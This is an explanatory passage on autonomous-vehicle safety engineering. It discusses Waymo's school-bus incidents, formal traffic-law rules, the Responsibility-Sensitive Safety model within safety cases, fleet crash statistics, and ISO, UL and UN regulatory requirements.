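On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the system then sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus,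 and nobody was hurt.

This was one of many such incidents. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. By December, when Michigan Public (2025) reported that Waymo planned a software recall, Austin's school district had documented 19 cases. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA later opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.

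Texas law required the car in Austin to remain stopped, but RSS would not have. A whole lane separated the car from the bus, so under RSS the lateral distance was safe and the situation was not dangerous. Because a child could have been hidden in front of the bus, the 2017 formula would have limited the car's speed, but it would not have required the car to stay stopped. If the hidden spot was 4 m to the side of the car's path, for example, the car could have passed at 4 m/s (14 km/h).

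In another of the Austin incidents, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. RSS would have required the car to remain able to stop before it reached the student's path. It would still have allowed the car to move closer, since the required distance at 2 m/s is only about 2.4 m, and to pass the bus once the student was out of the way. The law makes drivers wait longer because other children may follow without looking.

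### Writing traffic law as formal rules

Engineers could cover more of these hazards by translating traffic law into rules that software can check alongside RSS. One way is to use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic so that a formula can describe the order of events. The Texas school bus law, for example, could become:

always (signals on → (not passing until (bus moves off, or bus driver waves the car on, or signals go off)))

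"Until" must be weak here, so that the car may wait indefinitely if none of these things happens. A guard could check a learned planner's intended path against the formula, just as it checks RSS distances.

The formula would have forbidden the car in Austin to pass, but only if the system had registered that the signals were on. A guard that relied on the remote worker's wrong answer would have detected no violation.

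The formula also needs exceptions. Texas law does not require drivers to stop for a bus on the opposite roadway of a divided road, so the car must know whether the road is divided. It must also recognise when the bus driver waves it on. If the signals come on when the car is 5 m from the bus and travelling at 15 m/s, it cannot stop in time, so the formula must specify when a car is too close to stop. That requires a braking calculation much like the one in RSS.

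Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard traffic laws as well defined except for the duty of care. Of these laws, the duty of care matters most in the Santa Monica case. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so a formal version of that limit would have allowed the car to travel at 17 mph. To formalize "appropriate caution", someone must first decide what speed is appropriate outside a school at 8:30 a.m.

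Adding traffic laws to RSS also creates conflicts. Braking always satisfies the basic RSS constraints, but some traffic laws forbid stopping in places such as railway crossings. If another driver cuts in just beyond the tracks and stops, the car behind may have to choose between stopping on the crossing and hitting the car in front. The RSS proof would no longer show that the car always has a permitted action.

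Rulebooks, one of the models that IEEE's working group reviewed, resolves such conflicts by ranking the rules. It scores each possible path on how badly the path would break each rule, and the car takes the path that violates the most important rules least. A collision rule could rate an impact at 29 km/h as less serious than one at 50 km/h, so the car would brake for the pedestrian at the red light even if it could not stop in time.

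Ranking works less well for lawful exceptions. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and the car must cross a solid line to pass it. If not crossing the line ranks above progress, the car may wait behind the van indefinitely. If progress ranks higher, the car may also cross the line to save a few seconds behind a slow cyclist. People usually accept crossing the line to pass an obstruction when the other lane is clear. Engineers have to write that exception into the rule and define "obstruction" precisely enough to distinguish a parked van from one waiting in traffic.

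Someone also has to rank the rules. If regulators leave two rules unranked, each manufacturer can choose which to follow when they conflict. Ranking also weakens the guarantee, because a car that follows the ranking may still break a rule when every available path breaks one.

California law requires a driver who has injured someone to stop at the scene, but a driver whose crash damaged only property should stop where the car will not obstruct traffic. A car following formal versions of both rules would need to determine whether anyone was hurt, and in the Cruise case the software had misjudged the collision. A simpler rule would keep the car still after any collision until a person had checked around and underneath it. Cars would then sometimes block the road after a minor bump, which Cruise's design was meant to avoid.

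## What evidence RSS contributes to a safety case

RSS is strongest on keeping a car from running into the vehicle ahead. Even a safety claim that narrow needs a good deal of evidence from other sources. Rules about school buses and crash scenes would each need their own branch of a safety case.

### A safety case for one claim

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car does not cause rear-end collisions within its ODD, which covers dry motorways at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). A learned planner drives the car, and an RSS guard checks the planner's commands using the values from the running example. When the car and the one ahead are both travelling at 30 m/s, the guard must keep a gap of about 79 m between them.

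The claim can't be tested until "cause" is defined. A car can cause a rear-end collision by hitting the vehicle ahead, braking too hard for the driver behind, or cutting in too close. Under RSS, the car caused any of these collisions if it broke the rules first. A regulator might not accept that definition. For instance, if the car ahead swerves around a broken-down vehicle at the last moment, RSS may not hold the automated car responsible for hitting the broken-down vehicle, though many people would. The manufacturer could instead promise that its car will never hit a vehicle ahead, but the proof does not cover that stricter claim.

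With the RSS definition, the claim depends on five narrower ones, all of which have to be true.

| Sub-claim | What RSS supplies | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is sound | A proof by induction, and a machine-checked proof for two cars in one lane | Agreement that the RSS definition of responsibility is the right one |
| The assumptions hold | A list of the limits that matter, and the effect of each on the safe distance | Measurements of how hard vehicles brake on these motorways, and a way to detect wet or icy patches |
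| The sensing state is accurate enough | A test of which errors matter: those that make an unsafe gap look safe | Error rates from recordings with a reliable reference, including missed vehicles |
| The guard is correctly built | A short specification to check the software against | Code verification, timing measurements and tests that the guard really overrides the planner |
| The brakes deliver | The required performance: 4 m/s² within half a second | Track tests with different loads, tyres and temperatures, and a maintenance plan |

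RSS proves only the first sub-claim. For the others it mainly supplies a pass threshold, which is still valuable. Without a safety model, engineers who test the brakes know that a shorter stopping distance is better, but not how short it must be. In this case, the brakes must deliver at least 4 m/s². If worn brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², the guard's 79 m gap is 17 m too short in the worst case at motorway speed.

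The weakest sub-claim largely determines the strength of the whole case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assumptions fail dangerously once in 10⁶ hours, sensing once in 10⁵ hours, and the guard and the brakes each once in 10⁸ hours. Adding these rates gives an upper limit of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, whether or not the failures are related. Sensing accounts for nine-tenths of that total, so halving the sensing failures would cut it almost in half, while a more rigorous proof of the rule would not change it.

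The manufacturer must also show that the five sub-claims together are enough. A guard that checks only the gap ahead could meet its specification and still let the planner brake at 10 m/s² in response to a shadow, or cut in 15 m ahead of another car. The specification in the fourth row must therefore include the car's own braking limit and the lateral rules.

### Proving, testing and counting

Engineers can use the same RSS rules to prove properties of a car, score its simulated drives, or count its violations on the road, but these uses support different claims.

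The RSS proof covers every situation within its assumptions, including those nobody has thought to test. But it does not show how often those assumptions hold on a real motorway, so it cannot support a claim about the number of crashes.

RSS can serve as the pass criterion in simulation tests. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that the simplest alternative, recording whether a crash happened, misses critical situations that end without one. Suppose a simulated car follows another at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m, and the car ahead never brakes. The run ends without a crash, but it counts as dangerous under RSS because the gap should have been at least 79 m.

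RSS also helps testers set aside crashes that the car could not have prevented. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) searches a simulator for likely ways a car can fail. Such a search tends to return unavoidable crashes, such as a pedestrian walking straight into the car. Using a subset of the RSS rules to check which party broke a rule lets the search concentrate on crashes for which the car is responsible.

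Hasuo considers demonstrated compliance with RSS rules strong evidence that a car acted responsibly, and cites a case study that applied RSS to NHTSA's catalogue of situations that typically precede crashes. However, a compliance test covers only the scenarios that testers run. The test is also partly circular for a car with an RSS guard, because both use the same formula. If the formula has the wrong braking limit, the car will pass the test but be unsafe. Testers should therefore also record collisions and near-collisions using a measure independent of RSS.

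RSS's yes-or-no classification is also crude, because at 30 m/s it counts gaps of 78 m and 8 m equally as dangerous. *Criticality Metrics* describes an extension that measures how long a car fails to resolve the danger, and notes that RSS misses certain edge cases.

A company could count how often its cars break RSS rules on the road. Violations are far more common than crashes, so a count would reveal a change much sooner. According to *Quantitative Risk Indices for Autonomous Vehicle Training Systems* (2021), researchers usually define a near-miss by a "sudden" manoeuvre that people label by hand, which makes the category arbitrary. The RSS definition is better because software can apply it the same way every time. *Quantitative Risk Indices* also extends RSS to estimate how likely an accident is once the safe distance is violated or an assumption fails.

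A count of violations is evidence about safety only if violations predict crashes. The soundness of the rule shows that a car that keeps its distance avoids a certain kind of crash, but not that a car that follows more closely will crash often. Many human drivers leave much less than 79 m at motorway speed for years without hitting anyone. The studies that *eRSS-RAMP* cites fit the formula to recordings of everyday driving, which is not the same as predicting who will crash.

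Testing the prediction directly would take a great deal of driving. If researchers split drivers into two equal groups by how often they break the rules, and the worse group had 50% more injury crashes, they would need about 200 crashes for a good chance of detecting the difference. Human drivers in ordinary city traffic are involved in roughly 0.6 front-to-rear injury crashes per million miles, so the study would need over 300 million miles of driving with every gap measured accurately.

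A count of RSS violations would be fairer if it included only the car's failures to make the proper response. When another driver cuts in, the gap becomes unsafe through no fault of the car behind, so a count of all dangerous situations partly measures how local drivers behave. The log must also come from sensors that detect the other vehicles, because a car that fails to detect a lorry records no violation when it nearly hits the lorry. These weaknesses matter less when engineers compare two software versions on the same roads. If violations triple after an update, the engineers have good reason to investigate before anyone is hurt.

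### The 2017 case against mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS partly because they thought a manufacturer could never drive far enough to show that its cars were safe. They put the fatality rate of human driving at 10⁻⁶ per hour and assumed that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. They took this figure partly from aviation, citing it as the probability that a wing will spontaneously detach in mid-air.

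If a car has probability p of crashing in each hour, the probability that it completes 1/p hours without a crash is (1 − p)^(1/p). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this is at least e⁻², or about 13%, for p below 0.1. A test that passes any car with no crashes over that many hours would therefore pass this one at least 13% of the time, and about 37% of the time when p is small. In their example, a system that crashes ten times as often as the target allows could complete 10⁸ hours of testing without a crash.

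A record with no crashes still puts an upper limit on the crash rate. If a car crashes at a constant rate r, the probability of no crashes in N hours is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N hours without a crash, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/N. Showing that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion hours without a crash, or about 90 billion miles at the average speed of about 30 mph that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume.

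"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that changing even one line of code creates a new system, because the car may then reach different situations and other drivers may react differently. The count of test miles would have to start again after every update.

In principle, any software update can call earlier driving evidence into question, but in practice most of that evidence can survive a small change. A fix to the back-seat display leaves almost all of it intact. A retrained planner leaves much less, and nobody can say how much without an argument about what changed. The argument that testing would take too many miles is decisive against proving a rate of 10⁻⁹ by driving, but it is much weaker for common outcomes, such as minor injuries, or for a comparison with human drivers.

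An RSS guard can reduce the test driving a safety case requires, because engineers can measure two less rare failures instead of one very rare one. Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that its car causes no more than one rear-end collision in ten million hours. By the 3/N rule, its cars must drive 30 million hours without such a collision, which would take 1,000 cars about eight years at ten hours a day each. Now suppose the planner alone would let the gap become unsafe, and fail to correct it, once in 1,000 hours. The same fleet would record about 30 such events in three days. If the guard fails in at most one of every 10,000 of these events, the planner and guard both fail at most once in ten million hours. Engineers could support the guard's failure rate with 30,000 staged emergencies in which it never fails.

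After retraining the planner, developers would repeat the three days of driving but could keep the test results for the RSS guard. Testing the planner and guard separately is the most useful thing RSS offers against the mileage problem, but it works only under two conditions. First, the guard must be no more likely to fail when the planner fails than at other times. Shared perception can violate this condition, as in the fusion argument. Second, the staged emergencies used to test the guard must resemble the ones the new planner gets into.

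### What Waymo's record can support

Fleets have driven much further since 2017. Waymo reports on its safety data page that by June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

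| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Front-to-rear injury crashes | 169 | 88 | −48% |

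The counts in the first three rows follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes. Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance cannot explain the difference between 3 and 58, because even the top of the 95% confidence interval is only about nine crashes.

The human figures come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas. Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and excludes motorways. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

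The comparison group is everyone who drives in the area, including drunk, tired and distracted people in old cars. Careful drivers in new cars would be a stricter comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this using liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property-damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower than for all drivers, and 86% and 90% lower than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. Liability claims are closer than crash counts to the RSS question of who was responsible.

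The record also helps answer the objection about software updates. Waymo pools data from all its releases, so the data cannot certify any single release. But according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles. It was 82% after 271.3 million miles, nearly all of them driven later and on newer software. Waymo refined its human benchmark between the two figures, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, a process that keeps producing safe releases is some evidence that the next release will be safe.

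The data therefore support the claim that, on surface streets in these cities, Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had. They do not support the same claim about driving in snow, which is rare in all five areas, or about other companies' cars. Analysts also note that Waymo uses only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about fatalities alone. Its 271.3 million miles are only about 0.3% of the distance needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

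Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought statistics would be useful only if automated cars had several orders of magnitude fewer accidents. A 95% reduction is a factor of about 20, a little more than one order of magnitude. Whether the public will accept that is a political question, but it is now statistically possible to show a reduction of that size.

Waymo's figures provide almost no support for the motorway claim in the worked example. They cover surface streets, and front-to-rear crashes are the type in which Waymo's cars improve least on human drivers. If the number of human injury crashes were not adjusted for under-reporting, the 48% reduction would shrink to about 23%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains that when the rate of one type of crash falls by more than the total, that type makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. Front-to-rear crashes instead make up a larger share,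 at 48% of Waymo's crashes, when they would be about 17% of the human total.

The counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those in which someone hits a Waymo car from behind, so they don't show that Waymo's cars often run into the vehicle ahead. In 34 front-to-rear crashes, an airbag deployed in at least one vehicle, but airbags deployed in a Waymo car only about 13 times across all types of crash. In at least 21 of the 34, therefore, airbags deployed only in other vehicles. Frontal airbags usually deploy in the car that does the hitting, so other drivers probably ran into the Waymo car in most of these crashes.

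Under RSS, the driver behind would usually be responsible for a rear-end crash. These crashes still injure people, and an automated car that hesitates or stops unexpectedly may be hit more often. Crash data can reveal such a problem, which a proof about responsibility would not cover.

### How Waymo argues that a release is safe

According to Waymo, the top-level goal of its safety case is a driverless system with an absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the possible hazards along several dimensions, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses both the claims and the evidence before deployment. It does not treat its crash record as its safety case, because it has to decide whether to release new software before that software has built up a record.

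Waymo tests every candidate configuration against these criteria with methods that cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. In the safety case, Waymo explains the system, methods, measures and test results, and includes an independent analysis of whether the process is appropriate. The crash record is a later check on the criteria, which would be wrong if a release that met them crashed more than expected.

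One of the methods compares the car with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the hazard. This is a stricter standard than the average driver in the crash statistics. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

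RSS roughly guarantees the first role, not causing a crash, but not the second, which is largely about surviving other people's mistakes. When others make mistakes, RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre only if a suitable one exists. A manufacturer that proved only compliance with RSS would therefore leave much of the vehicle's performance in the second role unexamined.

RSS could still be one of the acceptance criteria for driving behaviour. For example, a company might require a release to make the proper response in every one of a set of simulated cut-ins. Outsiders would benefit from having a criterion that anyone can recalculate. They can already recalculate Waymo's crash rates from federal crash reports and the company's published mileage files, but they depend much more on Waymo's own judgement before a release.

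### Where a formal rule fits in the standards

Several industry standards describe what a manufacturer's safety case should cover. None requires RSS or any other driving model, but a formal rule fits naturally into each.

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could keep control. The rating determines how rigorous the development must be, from level A to level D. Level D, the strictest, sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that these requirements are not designed for traffic in which many road users react to one another.

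The standard does suit the guard, however, because it allows engineers to divide a requirement between independent parts. In the extreme case, one part can carry the full requirement while the other meets only ordinary quality standards. A small RSS guard built to level D could therefore in principle supervise a neural network that could never meet level D. Engineers would have to show that no fault in the network can disable the guard, which is difficult if the two share a computer, a power supply or a perception system.

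ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, which can result from sensor limitations, gaps in the specification, or foreseeable misuse. An example is a planner that works as built but pulls out in front of a lorry. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual trailer, and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. RSS gives them a definition of dangerous behaviour to use in this search, but it cannot be used to identify the scenarios they have failed to imagine.

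ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the AI components of road vehicles, including the safety requirements for a trained model, the data used to train and test it, and its monitoring after release. The RSS formula can be used to write exact requirements, for instance that the network must not overestimate the speed of the vehicle ahead by more than 1 m/s. With a vaguer requirement, such as "detect vehicles accurately", nobody can tell when a network has met it.

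ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating an automated driving system as a whole. In a safety case for the whole system, RSS provides part of the evidence about driving behaviour, alongside evidence on remote assistance, what the car does after a failure, and how it handles passengers.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the standard most directly concerned with safety cases. It requires an independent assessment and lists topics and pitfalls that a safety case must address, but it does not set a crash rate or prescribe any technology. Koopman led the original drafting, and his analysis of RSS showed how much depends on road friction. A manufacturer could cite the RSS proof under UL 4600, but would have to defend the theorem's premises as carefully as the theorem itself.

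UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the case remain true once cars are on the road. RSS is a good source of these because its assumptions are numerical. The manufacturer in the worked example could monitor how often vehicles ahead brake harder than 8 m/s². If its case assumes this happens once in ten million kilometres and the fleet records it once in a million, that assumption is false, even if no car has crashed.

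### What regulators require

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 follow the same approach as UL 4600. They were issued under two treaties, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The Korea Herald reported that a UN official told AFP he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

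According to Sidley's summary of the draft, the safety case is one of several requirements. Regulators would also audit the manufacturer's safety management over the whole life of the vehicle. The evidence would come from test tracks, real roads and simulation, and the manufacturer would have to show that its simulations are credible. After launch, it would have to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns.

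Compliance with RSS alone could not satisfy these rules. Under the draft, when a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The basic RSS rules impose no such duty, for example in the case of the pedestrian who steps out against the light. The draft also requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, which depends on perception. RSS would be better suited to the requirement not to cause a collision, but the authority would still ask how the manufacturer chose the parameter values.

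The rules bind a manufacturer to different degrees depending on where it sells its cars. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 will recognise one another's approvals, so if one authority accepts a safety case, the manufacturer could be able to sell in many countries. Under Regulation No. 26, however, each country that signed the treaty decides through its own procedures whether to adopt all or part of the regulation, and must explain in writing if it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

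The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area, vehicles on a predefined route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. RSS could help define "careful" precisely, but a comparison with competent drivers also covers how well a car copes with other people's errors.

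The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general standards, and NHTSA investigates defects and collects crash reports. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though it may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

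A formal rule might suit American law better than a safety case in one respect, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and a distance formula with fixed values is both. NHTSA could measure on a test track whether a car keeps the required gap. Such a test would be easy to enforce, but it would provide little evidence of whether the car can detect pedestrians or handle ice.

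China is also moving towards more detailed rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the industry ministry is drafting mandatory national standards that build on the UN text and add technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Both kinds of system drive the car under certain conditions, but only Level 3 needs a person ready to take over. Such standards could easily include numerical limits on following distance or braking.

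According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the UN text, with final proposals due by January 2029. In 2017, RSS's developers asked for common values for its braking limits. Regulators who want such values have until the 2029 deadline to agree on them.
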